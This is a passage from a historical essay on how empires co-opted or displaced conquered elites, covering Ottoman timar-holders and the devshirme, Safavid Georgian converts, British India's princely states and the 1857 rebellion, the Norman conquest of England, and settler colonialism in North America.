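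| Resigned, declined the timar or took another post | 16 |
| Broke the rules of the job | 10 |
| Old age, illness or disability | 10 |
| Committed a crime | 9 |
| Obtained the timar by fraud | 7 |
| Abandoned the estate | 4 |
| Died or disappeared in unusual circumstances | 4 |
| Had held the estate too long | 4 |
| Joined or fled to the enemy | 3 |
| False report | 3 |

Disloyalty accounts for three of the 102 cases, although officials could record only the betrayals they discovered. In one, the sons of an Albanian fortress commander lost their estate because they had been visiting Skanderbeg. Shirking was far more common. Of the 32 men who failed in their military duty, 26 had ignored a summons.

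Losing a timar did not always ruin a family. When a holder named Rayko was hanged for theft, his son Kraso received the estate. Almost all the holders who had grown too old to fight passed their timars to their sons.

The four men who had held their estates "too long" are harder to explain. Three had taken over from their fathers, and Şimşir thinks the government wanted to stop such families from becoming a local aristocracy. That would fit the sultans' wider aims, but four cases are not much evidence.

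Şimşir also finds that most holders kept an estate for only one to three years. He argues that this insecurity discouraged them from going on campaign, because they had little reason to spend heavily on a war for an estate they would soon lose. This is the commitment problem again, since a sultan who can dismiss anyone has difficulty persuading people to invest in serving him. But failure to serve could also have caused the short tenures, since men who ignored a summons would lose their estates quickly.

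The government also had trouble finding out what was happening on the estates. In 1453 officials heard that a holder named Yovan had died, so they gave his timar to two cavalrymen who had lost their own. Yovan was alive, and it took well over a year for anyone to correct the mistake. Şimşir suspects the two cavalrymen of starting the rumour.

### Tribal chiefs in Anatolia

The Ottomans also kept many Muslim nobles. In Karaman, a Turkish principality in central Anatolia, most timar-holders after the annexation came from the old aristocracy, and the government gave some tribal chiefs the taxes of their own tribes. These nobles and chiefs still repeatedly sided with pretenders or foreign rulers. The government gave later generations timars in other provinces, where they had no tribe to support them. Inalcik credits this gradual approach with ending the disloyalty.

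Absorption went worse in Dulkadir, further east. The Ottomans installed a vassal ruler there in 1515, then killed him and annexed the principality in 1522. Görtan (2024), in *Rural Order, Revolt and Messianism in the Early Sixteenth Century Anatolia*, studied the tribes of Bozok, a district of the former principality. The government gave some chiefs the taxes of clans they were not related to. Görtan argues that this turned the chiefs into state functionaries and may have angered both them and the clans that now had to pay outsiders. Taxes also made it harder for herders to maintain their flocks.

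Tribes from Bozok supported several revolts between 1519 and 1527. Religion mattered too, because many rebels followed holy men and sympathised with the Shia Safavids of Iran. But according to Ottoman chroniclers, the grand vizier Ibrahim Pasha broke the last of the revolts by promising Dulkadir chiefs their timars back. The chiefs deserted the rebel leader, and Ottoman troops then killed him. This suggests that lost income had been an important grievance for the chiefs, though their followers may have had other motives.

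### Why Wallachia and Moldavia stayed vassals

Wallachia and Moldavia, two principalities north of the Danube in what are now Romania and Moldova, never reached Inalcik's second stage. They began paying tribute in the fifteenth century but kept their own princes, nobles and church. The Ottomans took some fortresses and border districts but did not introduce timars in the rest of either principality.

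The Romanian historian P. P. Panaitescu argued in the 1940s that the Ottomans had little reason to annex the principalities, which lay away from the main invasion route through Belgrade towards Vienna and were more profitable as tributaries. They supplied Istanbul with grain and sheep, and rivals for the throne paid heavily for the sultan's support.

Profit was probably not the only reason. Annexation could have meant a war with Hungary or Poland, and the principalities could fight. In 1595 the grand vizier Sinan Pasha occupied Wallachia and started turning it into a province, but Prince Michael the Brave and his allies drove him out within months. That failure must have made tribute look more attractive than direct rule.

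The Ottomans could also control a prince without annexing his country, because they had others who could replace him. Şimşir found that in 1448 they gave a timar near Sofia to Dan, the son of a former prince of Wallachia. He left it without permission in 1450 and later fought for the Wallachian throne. From the early eighteenth century, the sultans usually appointed princes from Greek families in Istanbul. The local nobles kept their estates but lost their country's highest office.

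### Taking boys from Christian families

The *devshirme* was a levy of boys, mostly from Christian villages in the Balkans. Officials were supposed to take one boy from every forty households, but they came irregularly and the numbers varied. Khodarkovsky and Uyama report an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 boys in total. That averages roughly 700 to 1,000 a year over three centuries, though the levy peaked in the mid-sixteenth century and was rare after that.

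The boys had to convert to Islam and learn Turkish. Most became soldiers, many of them in the janissaries. The most promising went to a palace school, where they studied law, history, theology, Persian and Arabic. Many of its graduates became grand viziers.

Sokollu Mehmed, a Serb from Bosnia, was grand vizier under three sultans from 1565 to 1579. Before that, he had persuaded Süleyman I to restore the Serbian patriarchate of Peć, the head office of the Serbian church. His brother, or another close relative, became patriarch.

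Some parents saw the levy as a way for a son to advance, while others paid bribes to keep their boys. Officers sometimes took more children than they should have and sold the extras as slaves. Historians disagree about whether the recruits themselves were legally slaves, but either way their families could not simply refuse.

In most cases the sultans were using force to create a new elite rather than co-opting a conquered one, since the peasants' sons they took had no office or followers to bring with them. Sokollu is harder to classify, because he came from a family of minor nobles and the Serbian clergy benefited from his rise. But the state had still taken him as a boy, without offering him the kind of bargain it offered a Serbian noble who accepted a timar.

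The new elite also helped the sultans push older ones aside. Under Mehmed II, most grand viziers came from the sultan's slaves and servants, whether levied, captured or bought. Inalcik writes that the old aristocratic families lost much of their importance during Mehmed's reign. These included Turkish families as well as conquered ones. Mehmed executed Çandarlı Halil, a grand vizier from the most powerful of these families, soon after taking Constantinople.

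### Georgian captives in Safavid Iran

The Safavids used their own converts, mostly Georgian captives, to weaken the Turkic tribal leaders who had brought the dynasty to power. Converts held 21 of 92 leading posts in 1629 and at least 23 of 37 thirty years later. The two counts cover different sets of posts, so they are only a rough measure of the converts' growing influence.

According to Khodarkovsky and Uyama, boys from the devshirme assimilated quickly and did not form close-knit groups of compatriots, whereas many of the leading Georgians came from royal or noble families and kept close ties to their relatives and homeland. The shahs could therefore send them home to govern. Rostam Khan, a prince raised in the Safavid capital, became viceroy of the Georgian kingdom of Kartli in the 1630s. He crushed resistance there and spread Persian customs, but he also protected the Georgians' Christian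 identity.

Those family ties brought Georgian feuds into Safavid politics. Rostam Khan was involved in Shah Safi's killing of Imam Quli Khan and his sons, who belonged to the rival Undiladze family. Khodarkovsky and Uyama think factionalism among the elites, including the Georgians, contributed to the dynasty's decline.

The contrast with the Ottomans is real but easy to exaggerate. Sokollu looked after his relatives, and the historian Metin Kunt found that officials from Albania and Bosnia competed with those from the Caucasus in the seventeenth-century Ottoman government. Men without local followers could also become dangerous as a group. In 1622 janissaries overthrew Sultan Osman II, and his captors killed him.

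### Were Eurasian empires more open at the top?

Khodarkovsky and Uyama argue that the land empires of Eurasia admitted conquered outsiders to the highest levels of power more readily than European empires did. They suggest that these empires drew a less clear line between a ruling nation and its colonies. Emperors also used outsiders to check their own nobles, who had less protection from law and heredity than European nobles did.

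The examples from the top of government are persuasive. In Mughal India, whose Muslim rulers came from Central Asia, Hindus made up about 32% of the nobility by the early eighteenth century. Britain, by contrast, later excluded Indians from high office there. But many of the outsiders in these examples had to give up their religion to be promoted. A Serb could run the Ottoman government only as a Muslim, and the state had no comparable position for one who stayed Christian.

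Openness could also cause problems, because a conqueror who rewards every new elite without displacing the old ones can eventually run out of rewards. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb conquered much of southern India and gave its nobles high ranks, which entitled them to revenue from land. There wasn't enough land for all the nobles, and the shortage set them against each other.

### The old story of Ottoman decline

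Historians used to date the empire's decline from the late sixteenth century, when the devshirme was fading and local notables were gaining power. If they were right, the Ottomans would seem to have flourished by keeping local elites weak and declined after letting them regain power.

The story goes back partly to Ottoman officials. Mustafa Ali, a historian and bureaucrat, blamed the troubles of his time on Sultan Murad III, who preferred recruits from the eastern borderlands to boys from the levy. But Ali was also aggrieved about his own career, which he believed should have gone better. In Iran, observers made the opposite complaint, blaming decline on the rise of the slave officials. In both empires, people who disliked the new recruits took their arrival as a sign of decay.

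Most historians now describe a change in how the empire worked. Khodarkovsky and Uyama write that the devshirme faded because the bureaucracy became more routine and power moved from the sultan to the households of his ministers and governors. Greene adds that tight central control had never lasted long in some provinces. The Ottomans assigned a career officer to Palestine in 1520, but Bedouin chiefs were governing it with official approval by the end of the century. Apart from Hungary, the empire kept most of its territory until the late eighteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with two hundred years of steady collapse.

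Greene argues that the arrangement was very stable but won little commitment from most subjects. The notables of Nablus, a town in Palestine, fought Napoleon's army when it invaded in 1799, but they were defending their own district and had little interest in fighting for the sultan far from home. This limited commitment was enough while the empire's enemies were manageable, but once it faced repeated wars with Russia, the sultan needed far more men and money than local notables were willing to give him.

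## Leaving princes on their thrones: British India

Like the Ottomans, the British in India kept removing vassal rulers, until they nearly lost the north of the country to a rebellion in 1857. They then promised to stop, and several hundred princes kept their thrones until the British left in 1947.

Until 1858 the British ruled India through the East India Company, a trading company with its own army and a governor-general at its head. It won its first large territories after 1757, while the Mughal Empire was breaking up and several Indian states were still strong enough to beat the Company.

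### The subsidiary alliance

The Company couldn't conquer all these states at once, so it turned many of their rulers into dependent allies. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, relied heavily on a treaty called a *subsidiary alliance*. The details varied, but typically:

- The prince kept his throne and governed his own subjects.
- He paid for Company troops, under British officers, to be stationed in or near his state.
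- He gave up his foreign policy and could not employ other Europeans without permission.
- He accepted a Resident, a British official who lived at his court.

The prince paid for the Company's soldiers, and in return the Company protected him from his neighbours, relatives and subjects. A prince who couldn't keep up the payments could hand over land instead. In 1801 Wellesley made the ruler of Awadh, a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain, give up about half his territory.

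Thomas Munro, a Company officer in southern India, warned in 1817 that a prince protected by British troops could oppress his people without fearing a revolt. The Company could then annex the state for misgovernment that its own troops had made possible.

By 1818 the Company had defeated its main rivals in central India, the Marathas. All the remaining states in its orbit had to accept it as the "paramount power", according to *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010). Many treaties limited the size of a prince's army. In the states Iyer studied, yearly tribute ranged from nothing to 28% of revenue.

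The Resident's job resembled that of a Mongol darughachi, and the British later used a similar arrangement in Egypt. But Residents often struggled to find out what was happening. *India's Princes, the Ingenious Rebels against the Crown* (Pillai 2021) describes a Resident in Hyderabad who complained that the court kept him away from important people. In 1922 a successor said he had not had even five minutes alone with the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler. Some princes bribed Residents or gave jobs to the Residents' illegitimate children. The rulers of Jaipur hid millions of rupees of revenue for decades to avoid paying more tribute.

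### How much of India the princes ruled

In 1911 the princely states covered about 45% of India's area, excluding Burma and Sind, and held about 23% of its people. The British recognised some 680 states, but most were tiny. Pillai uses a later count of 562. Nearly 60% of these together covered 6,500 square miles, and 108 larger states covered well over 500,000. Hyderabad alone had nearly ten million people in the 1890s.

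The Indian Civil Service held most of the senior posts in the rest of the country, known as British India. Around 1900 it had about 1,000 members for some 230 million people, or roughly one for every 230,000. All but a few dozen of the members were British.

This ratio describes the part of India that had no princes, where the British relied on a huge number of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers. It therefore does not prove that the British needed the princes, though it is often cited as proof. At the same ratio, governing the princely states as well would have taken only about 300 more civil servants. By leaving the princes in place, the British saved much more on conquest, garrisons and putting down revolts.

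### The annexations of 1848 to 1856

Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, thought that most of the remaining states should come under British rule. When a Hindu ruler had no son, custom allowed him to adopt an heir, and earlier governors-general had often accepted such adoptions. Dalhousie announced that a state should normally "lapse" to the Company if its ruler left no natural heir, a policy that became known as the *doctrine of lapse*.

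Fifteen rulers in Iyer's data died without a natural heir in the twelve years before Dalhousie arrived, and the Company annexed only one of their states. Under Dalhousie, eight rulers died without a natural heir, and he recommended annexing all eight states. The Company kept four of them: Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. Among the others, his superiors blocked the annexation of Karauli, and his successor gave back Ajaigarh.

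The Company could not use the doctrine to annex Awadh, because its king had heirs. In 1856 it annexed the kingdom anyway, on the grounds that he had governed it badly. An earlier treaty had obliged Awadh's rulers to promote their subjects' prosperity, so the complaint had some legal basis. But Dalhousie had written privately in 1848 that Awadh and Hyderabad were both on the way to British management.

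Awadh's rulers had been Company allies for decades. Other princes could see that loyalty had not saved them, which made British promises harder to believe.

### Did the annexations cause the rebellion of 1857?

The rebellion began in the Company's Bengal Army. Many of its Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, believed that the cartridges for their new rifles were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims. In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut mutinied after the army jailed 85 of their comrades for refusing to use the cartridges. They marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor their leader. Most of the Bengal Army's regiments soon mutinied or had to be disarmed.

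The sepoys had other grievances, including pay, promotion and a new rule that recruits must be willing to serve overseas. They also had their own ways of making decisions. *The 1857 Revolt*, a lecture from the University of Delhi's Institute of Lifelong Learning, describes a dispute over a British captain whose Indian subordinates were protecting him. One regiment demanded that they kill him or hand him over, and the two sides referred the matter to a council of Indian officers. The episode shows little sign that dispossessed princes were directing events.

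But the army's grievances are hard to separate from the annexation of Awadh, because most of the sepoys came from there. While Awadh was a separate kingdom, the Resident could also take up their families' legal disputes with its government, and annexation ended this privilege.

The countryside of Awadh offers the best evidence that taking power from an elite fed the revolt. Mukherjee (1980), in *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, studied its *talukdars*, landed magnates who collected revenue and kept their own armed men. After the annexation, British officials designed a new land settlement to break the talukdars' power, and it nearly halved their holdings. They worked in a hurry, wrongly assumed that landholding in Awadh was like that of a neighbouring province, and set taxes far too high in many areas.

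Nearly all the talukdars of southern Awadh joined the rebellion. Hanwant Singh, who had lost much of his land, sheltered a British officer and escorted him to safety, then told the officer he was going to Lucknow to help drive the British out.

More surprisingly, many peasants fought for their old lords. Lumen Learning's *The Great Uprising of 1857* notes that the talukdars' lost land had gone to peasant farmers, who might therefore have been expected to side with the British. Mukherjee argues that lords and peasants depended on each other and that heavy taxes gave them a common enemy. His finding that resistance was strongest where these ties were closest supports this argument.

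The doctrine of lapse had a weaker effect. It helped give the rebels one of their most famous leaders, Lakshmi Bai, the widow of Jhansi's last raja. But after the local sepoys mutinied, she spent months governing Jhansi and writing to the British for support before she fought them. There was much less fighting in Satara and Nagpur, also annexed by lapse, than in Awadh.

Punjab is an even stronger reason for caution. The Company had conquered it only eight years earlier, yet most of it did not rebel, and it supplied many of the troops who retook Delhi. Many Sikhs there disliked both the Mughals and the Bengal sepoys who had helped the Company conquer Punjab.

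Sayyid Ahmad Khan, a Muslim official who lived through the revolt, also doubted that lost thrones and estates explained it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes his view that "the governed not the governing class" had rebelled. He worked for the British and wanted to protect Muslim nobles from British reprisals, so he had reason to play down the elite's role.

The annexations probably did not start the rebellion, but in Awadh they helped turn a mutiny into a popular war. The British removed the king, cut the talukdars' estates and raised taxes within about fifteen months, so it is hard to tell which part of the policy did the most damage.

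### Which princes stayed loyal

Most of the major princes sided with the British or stayed out of the fighting. Patiala and other Sikh states helped keep open the road from Punjab to Delhi. The chief minister of Hyderabad, the largest state in the south, kept it under control after a crowd attacked the Residency. According to Lumen Learning, princes in central India who had kept their privileges stayed loyal even where sepoys rebelled.

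A prince who sided with the British could not always keep his army on their side. Sindhia, the ruler of Gwalior, backed the British, but the British-officered troops he paid for mutinied in 1857. When rebel leaders reached Gwalior the next year, most of his own army joined them and he fled. Holkar, the ruler of Indore, also declared for the British, while his troops joined the rebels. He claimed to have lost control of them, but Pillai thinks the British had some reason to suspect that he was supporting both sides.

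Lord Canning, Dalhousie's successor, later described the princely states as "breakwaters" against a wave that would otherwise have swept the British away. *The British Crown & the Indian States* paraphrases the remark. The Chamber of Princes published this work in the late 1920s to argue for better terms, so the princes naturally emphasized what Canning had said.

Canning's judgement is plausible, since a hostile Hyderabad or Patiala could have been disastrous. Princes who still had thrones in 1857 had more to lose, but there is also a selection effect, because many of them had got on well with the British. Others may have waited to see who was winning. Their conduct is consistent with the idea that leaving princes on their thrones made them more loyal, but it doesn't show how much more.

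### The promise of 1858

In 1858 the British government took over the East India Company's territories. Queen Victoria promised Indians in a proclamation, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." Canning's government then sent rulers documents guaranteeing that it would recognise adopted heirs.

The British also won back the talukdars of Awadh. Canning first declared most of their land confiscated, then returned estates to those who submitted. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Attack of the Mutineers on the Redan Battery at Lucknow*, subduing the rest of Awadh took another year after the fall of Lucknow and a complete reversal of the 1856 land settlement.

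For almost ninety years, the British kept their promise not to annex more states. In Iyer's data, only one more district came under direct rule after 1858, and the ruler of Gwalior exchanged it for other land. Keeping the promise was fairly easy because, as in Orissa, the states left to the princes tended to have poorer land. Breaking it would also have alarmed hundreds of other rulers whom the British now wanted as allies.

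Individual princes were much less secure than their dynasties. The British deposed a ruler at least once in 21 of the 71 states Iyer studied, usually replacing him with a relative. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, removed or suspended fifteen princes. As in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, replacements were easy to find.

The British also reduced the princes' powers without annexing their states. The Chamber of Princes complained that the government of British India set policies affecting the whole country and expected the states to go along. It wanted an impartial court because the government judged disputes to which it was a party. In 1926 the viceroy declared that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with the British on an equal footing.

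### Were people better off under the princes?

Iyer asked whether direct British rule had lasting effects on schools, health care and roads. Simply comparing directly ruled areas with princely states is misleading because the British tended to take the better farmland. The areas they took had more rain and less barren land, and had better harvests after independence.

Dalhousie's doctrine of lapse offered a natural experiment. A ruler's death without an heir between 1848 and 1856 made annexation more likely, but it should not otherwise have affected how many roads his former state had in the 1980s. Iyer therefore took the states still under Indian rulers in 1848 and compared those where such a death occurred with those where it did not.

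The British annexed 16 of the 20 modern districts where a ruler had died without an heir, compared with 18 of the other 161. After adjusting for geography, Iyer found that such a death raised the chance of annexation by about 67 percentage points. The share of villages with a road was 13.4 points lower in districts where a ruler had died without an heir. Because a death did not always lead to annexation, she divided 13.4 by 0.67 and estimated that direct rule lowered the share by about 20 points.

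Her estimates for 1981 and 1991 include:

| Share of villages with | Average | Estimated effect of direct rule |
|---|---|---|
| A middle school | 24.9% | −9.1 points |
| A primary health centre | 4.2% | −3.1 points |
| A primary health subcentre | 7.5% | −5.3 points |
| A road | 43.4% | −19.8 points |

She found no significant effect on primary schools or farm yields, but infant mortality and poverty were roughly a third higher in directly ruled areas in the early 1990s.

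As a check, Iyer looked at states whose rulers died without heirs after 1858, when the British no longer annexed such states. She found no significant gap between these states and others in her combined measure of public goods. This suggests that annexation caused the earlier gap, rather than some weakness in states whose rulers had no heirs.

The evidence is still weaker than it looks from the number of districts, because it depends on only four annexed states. When Iyer reassigned the deaths among states at random, a gap in the combined measure as large as the real one arose about 5% of the time. The figure for middle schools was 14%, so that result could more easily be due to chance. The gaps were also much smaller when she compared districts within the same modern Indian state.

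Iyer suggests that princes had better incentives than British officials. A prince could expect to rule for many years, whereas British officials moved constantly. In 1936 only a third of the district officers in British India had been in their current job for a year or more. A prince could also lose his throne if he governed very badly. Areas where the British had deposed a ruler for misrule later had no more public goods than directly ruled areas, which fits the idea that the quality of government mattered.

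Some princes introduced reforms before the British did. Baroda made primary education compulsory in 1892, while the British didn't pass a similar law in the nearby Central Provinces until 1920.

### Have the differences disappeared?

Iyer and Weir (2024) repeated the analysis in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, with census data from 2001 and 2011. They conclude that the gaps in schools, health centres and roads had closed by 2001, and credit government programmes that aimed to bring basic services to every village.

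The 2011 figures support this better than the 2001 figures do. The estimated gap in middle schools was 8.8 points in 1991 and still 8.0 in 2001, but the 2001 estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant. By 2011 the gaps in middle schools and roads were both close to zero.

Other measures are mixed. Jha and Talathi (2021), in *Impact of Colonial Institutions on Economic Growth and Development in India*, used satellite images of lights at night as a rough guide to income. Directly ruled districts had about 39% less light per person than indirectly ruled ones in 1993, and a smaller gap remained in 2019. Much of the difference came from areas where the British had collected revenue through landlords. But Iyer and Weir cite studies that find more private investment and less land inequality in directly ruled areas.

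These studies measure the later welfare of the population, not whether the princes made the empire cheaper or safer. A prince who built schools did not necessarily save the British money, and his educated subjects might even have been more likely to oppose British rule.

Iyer's tax figures are only weak evidence of whether the British profited more from ruling directly or from leaving princes in place. In the 1890s the princely states raised 3.42 rupees per person and had 3.20 left after paying tribute, so the British received about 0.22 rupees per princely subject. The British raised 2.47 rupees per person in the areas they ruled directly, but had to pay for governing them. To compare the two, we would also need to know what the British spent in each area and what the states' soldiers were worth to them.

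### Keeping educated Indians out of senior office

The 1858 proclamation also promised Indians of any race or religion fair access to government posts, as far as possible. The British kept this promise much less faithfully than the one to the princes. Candidates for the Indian Civil Service had to sit an examination in London, and in the late 1870s the government lowered the maximum age to 19, which made it even harder for Indians to compete. Lord Lytton, then viceroy, privately admitted that the government had chosen to cheat Indians of these posts rather than openly bar them.

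Sayyid Ahmad Khan had warned about a similar exclusion. He argued that the rebellion happened partly because no Indians sat on the council that made the laws, so the British didn't know how much people resented those laws. The first Indians the British appointed to the council, in 1862, were the Maharaja of Patiala, a nobleman from Benares, and a former chief minister of Gwalior.

Educated Indians owed their position to English education and to new professions such as law and journalism, so most were not a conquered elite in the strict sense, although many came from families that had served earlier rulers. The British had helped create this educated elite and then refused to share much power with it.

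The princes offered some Indians careers they couldn't have in British India. Pillai describes how Indian administrators rose to run large states, which undermined the British claim that Indians could not govern. One of them, Dadabhai Naoroji, served as chief minister of Baroda and entered the British Parliament in 1892, to the disgust of the governor of Bombay.

Exclusion from office helped launch the nationalist movement. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, made access to the civil service one of its first demands and wanted the examination held in India as well as London. Surendranath Banerjea, twice its president, had turned to political organising after he was dismissed from the service in 1874 over what he considered a minor error.

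But exclusion from the civil service doesn't explain how the Congress became a mass movement, because most of its later supporters were never going to join the service. They had grievances over taxes, prices, repression and foreign rule itself, and in 1919 British troops massacred hundreds of people at an unarmed gathering in Amritsar. From 1920 Mohandas Gandhi drew huge numbers of people into the movement by organising boycotts and non-cooperation with the government.

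The timing also counts against a simple version of the claim. The civil service examination was held in India from 1922, and by the early 1940s about half the service was Indian, yet the demand for independence kept growing. Perhaps the British acted too late. But there were only about 1,000 senior posts, so even completely fair selection would have excluded most educated Indians. Naoroji's career also suggests that high office doesn't necessarily make a man content with imperial rule, though he held office under a prince.

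Exclusion therefore probably gave the early movement many of its leaders and its first programme. Admitting these men sooner might have made the movement more moderate or delayed it, but there is little reason to think that doing so would have prevented it.

### Why the princes could not save the Raj

The princes did not reliably oppose nationalism at first, and several gave money to the early Indian National Congress. The British told Mysore to stop in 1887, and in 1899 they found that the ruler of Baroda was still contributing. Early nationalists often defended the princely states as places where Indians still governed themselves.

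The princes were also useful to the empire. In the First World War, Patiala provided more than 26,000 fighting men and the Rajput states more than 48,000. As the Congress became more radical, the British increasingly hoped that the princes would counterbalance it. A 1935 law offered them a large share of seats in the parliament of a new Indian federation, which would begin once enough princes joined. Pillai writes that most of them hesitated and argued over trivial matters instead of joining. The British dropped the plan after war broke out in 1939.

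The British left India in 1947 without protecting the princes. Vallabhbhai Patel, a Congress leader, offered the rulers inducements to join India and threatened those who held back. Most agreed, but the Nizam of Hyderabad refused, and India invaded his state in 1948. An official report, which the government suppressed, estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died during and after the invasion.

The British had chosen an elite that suited the crisis of 1857, when they needed allies who could keep order in their own territories and supply soldiers. But most of the opposition in the 1940s came from the towns and villages of British India, where the princes had no officials and few followers. The lawyers and journalists whom the British had kept at arm's length had much more influence there.

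British protection may also have made the princes weaker allies. As Munro had warned about the subsidiary alliance, a ruler whom the British would defend had less need to win over his subjects. Pillai finds that when viceroys interfered less between the wars, many princes returned to autocratic rule.

The British lost India for more reasons than backing the wrong elite. The Second World War had left Britain deeply in debt, its new Labour government was willing to leave, and sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in 1946. Educated Indians with more power might have negotiated a gentler departure, or just an earlier one. Still, the princes' failure suggests that an empire needs to keep reconsidering which elites can secure other people's cooperation, because this can change within a couple of generations.

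The princes faced another commitment problem after the British left. India's new government guaranteed them yearly incomes as partial compensation for the revenue they had given up, but it abolished the payments in 1971.

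## When conquerors excluded or destroyed local elites

William of Normandy conquered England in 1066 and removed almost its entire ruling class within twenty years, and his followers' families held the land for centuries. The British kept India's princes on their thrones and still lost India. If including local elites usually takes fewer resources and makes rule more durable, cases like the Norman conquest need explaining.

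### Norman England

The historian Marc Morris argues in History Hit's *Why Did the Anglo-Saxons Keep Rebelling Against William After the Norman Conquest?* that William first tried to create a genuinely mixed society that included the English. He promised Londoners that their laws would stay the same and sold the surviving English lords their own estates back. But the roughly 7,000 men he had brought with him expected land. He gave them the estates of Englishmen who had died fighting him and, as revolts continued, took land from living Englishmen too.

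York rebelled in 1068, and William built a castle there. It rebelled again early the next year, so he built a second one. That summer a Danish fleet came to support a third revolt. William couldn't hold the north with a few small garrisons, so in the winter of 1069–70 his troops burned barns and slaughtered cattle across Yorkshire to stop the region from feeding an invading army. Tens of thousands of people died in the famine that followed.

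Some rebels fought on at Ely, in the eastern marshes, after losing their Danish allies. According to World History Encyclopedia's *William the Conqueror & the Ely Rebellion*, they included Morcar, a former earl of Northumbria. After another revolt in 1075, William executed Waltheof, the last English earl. No English revolt seriously threatened the throne again.

Morris thinks William's early leniency encouraged the revolts. His English lords still had their lands and followers, and they thought one big rebellion would get rid of him. Cnut, the Danish king who conquered England in 1016, had instead executed nobles he considered dangerous. But Morris also notes that confiscation left more and more Englishmen with no stake in the new order, which is the usual argument for inclusion. William was lenient to some lords while dispossessing others, so it is hard to tell whether leniency or confiscation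 did more to cause the revolts. Cnut is also a poor example of pure exclusion, because he promoted Englishmen he trusted, including Godwine, the father of the king William defeated.

### How much land the English kept

In 1086 William's officials surveyed most of England and recorded the results in Domesday Book. It names landholders both before the conquest and at the time of the survey, so historians can measure how far one elite replaced another. Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, provisionally identify these English landholders in 1086:

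| Group | People | Yearly value of their land |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople listed individually as holding from the king | 44 | £1,515 |
| Clergy, monks and nuns holding from the king | 15 | £2,335 |
| Minor royal servants and others holding from the king | 376 | £886 |
| Laypeople holding only from another lord | 1,177 | £1,498 |
| Total | 1,612 | £6,234 |

The total is about 8% of the country's landed wealth. Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated 4%. Baxter and Lewis count as English anyone who had lived in England under Edward the Confessor, who died in 1066, so their figure includes some Normans who arrived before the conquest. Without the churchmen and nuns, the share is about 5%.

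The conquest was very profitable for William. His own lands, excluding those he let others hold, were worth about £16,300 a year, twice as much as Edward's had been. England's total landed wealth rose by 5%, even though the value of Yorkshire fell by two-thirds. William also paid his followers with confiscated estates, so replacing the old elite cost him much less than hiring officials and garrisons would have.

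Some of these gains came from ordinary people. The number of free peasants with land worth £1 a year or less fell from about 34,000 to 3,200. Most of them survived but fell into a more dependent class. Baxter and Lewis think higher rents were one reason landed wealth increased.

### What William kept

William replaced England's lords but kept much of its government. At first he kept some English sheriffs, the king's chief officials in the counties. *The Office of Sheriff in the Early Norman Period* (1918) attributes this to administrative necessity. Tofig was apparently still sheriff of Somerset in 1068, and Mærleswein remained sheriff of Lincolnshire until he joined the Danish attack on York. By 1071, about five years after the conquest, English sheriffs were rare.

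The courts lasted much longer. Huscroft writes that William and his successors preserved the courts of the shires (counties) and their subdivisions, the hundreds, partly because the system worked well. Keeping it also supported William's claim to be Edward's lawful heir. *The Sheriffs of William the Conqueror* (1983) notes that these courts heard many of the disputes that arose when Normans took over English land.

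Englishmen also helped produce Domesday Book. In Cambridgeshire, where lists of the jurors survive, about half were English. William could rule without English earls, but his officials still needed local people to tell them who had owned which land.

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* predicts that conquerors will govern a centralised society more indirectly. England was unusually centralised for its time, but William governed it directly. A working state may give a conqueror a leader to bargain with, but if its courts and tax system can run without the existing lords, those lords are also easier to replace.

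William had dealt with the threat from English lords, but he still had a principal-agent problem with the Normans who replaced them. Two of his new earls, Roger and Ralph, led the revolt of 1075, and his half-brother Odo joined a revolt against the next king in 1088. Some sheriffs passed their office to their sons, and *The Office of Sheriff in the Early Norman Period* accepts the view that William could not have dismissed all his sheriffs at once without risking a rebellion.

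The newcomers' descendants nevertheless kept their high status for generations. *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2014) uses the surnames of Oxford and Cambridge students to study how slowly families lose status. The Norman names in Domesday Book, such as Percy and Neville, formed a distinct high-status group. In general, a surname's initial advantage could last for 20 to 30 generations. But Clark and Cummins also found that high-status surnames of English origin declined very slowly, so the persistence of the Norman names probably reflects low social mobility in England rather than anything special about conquest.

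### Settlers who wanted land without its people

William's followers wanted estates with peasants to work them, whereas many settlers in North America and Australia wanted the land without the people who lived on it.

Wolfe (2006) argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Other colonisers preserve the society they conquer to exploit it, according to E-International Relations' summary of his argument. Settlers intend to stay, and native societies stand in the way of their claim to the land. Settlers can also import workers, such as the Africans enslaved in North America or the convicts transported to Australia. A native leader who can deliver taxes and labour therefore has little to offer them.

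Wolfe's "elimination" includes assimilation as well as killing and expulsion. In The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, he describes assimilation as a way of getting rid of native people by converting them into settlers. Under an 1887 law, for example, the American government dismantled native societies while including their members as individuals. The law divided many reservations into private plots and made the people who received them citizens. Much of the remaining land went to settlers, and by 1934 native landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

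The treatment of the Cherokee fits Wolfe's argument especially well. Cherokee soldiers fought alongside Andrew Jackson in 1814, and by the end of the 1820s the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. Some of its leaders owned plantations and enslaved people, as wealthy white Georgians did. Loyalty and a willingness to adopt the conqueror's way of life did not earn the Cherokee inclusion, because Georgia wanted their land. Jackson, by then president, signed a removal law in 1830, and in 1838 American troops drove about 16,000 Cherokee west, perhaps 4,000 of whom died.

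Even when the United States removed the Cherokee, it used part of their elite. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty in 1835 that gave up the nation's land in the east, although most Cherokee opposed it. The government needed these men to make the removal look legal, and it no longer needed them once they had signed.

### Why settlers first made alliances

Wolfe's theory explains removal better than it explains the long period before. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, settlers in North America depended on native peoples for trade, food and military help. The historian Richard White described the region around the Great Lakes as a "middle ground", where neither the French nor their native allies could simply impose their will. The Iroquois nations, further east, could play the French and British off against each other.

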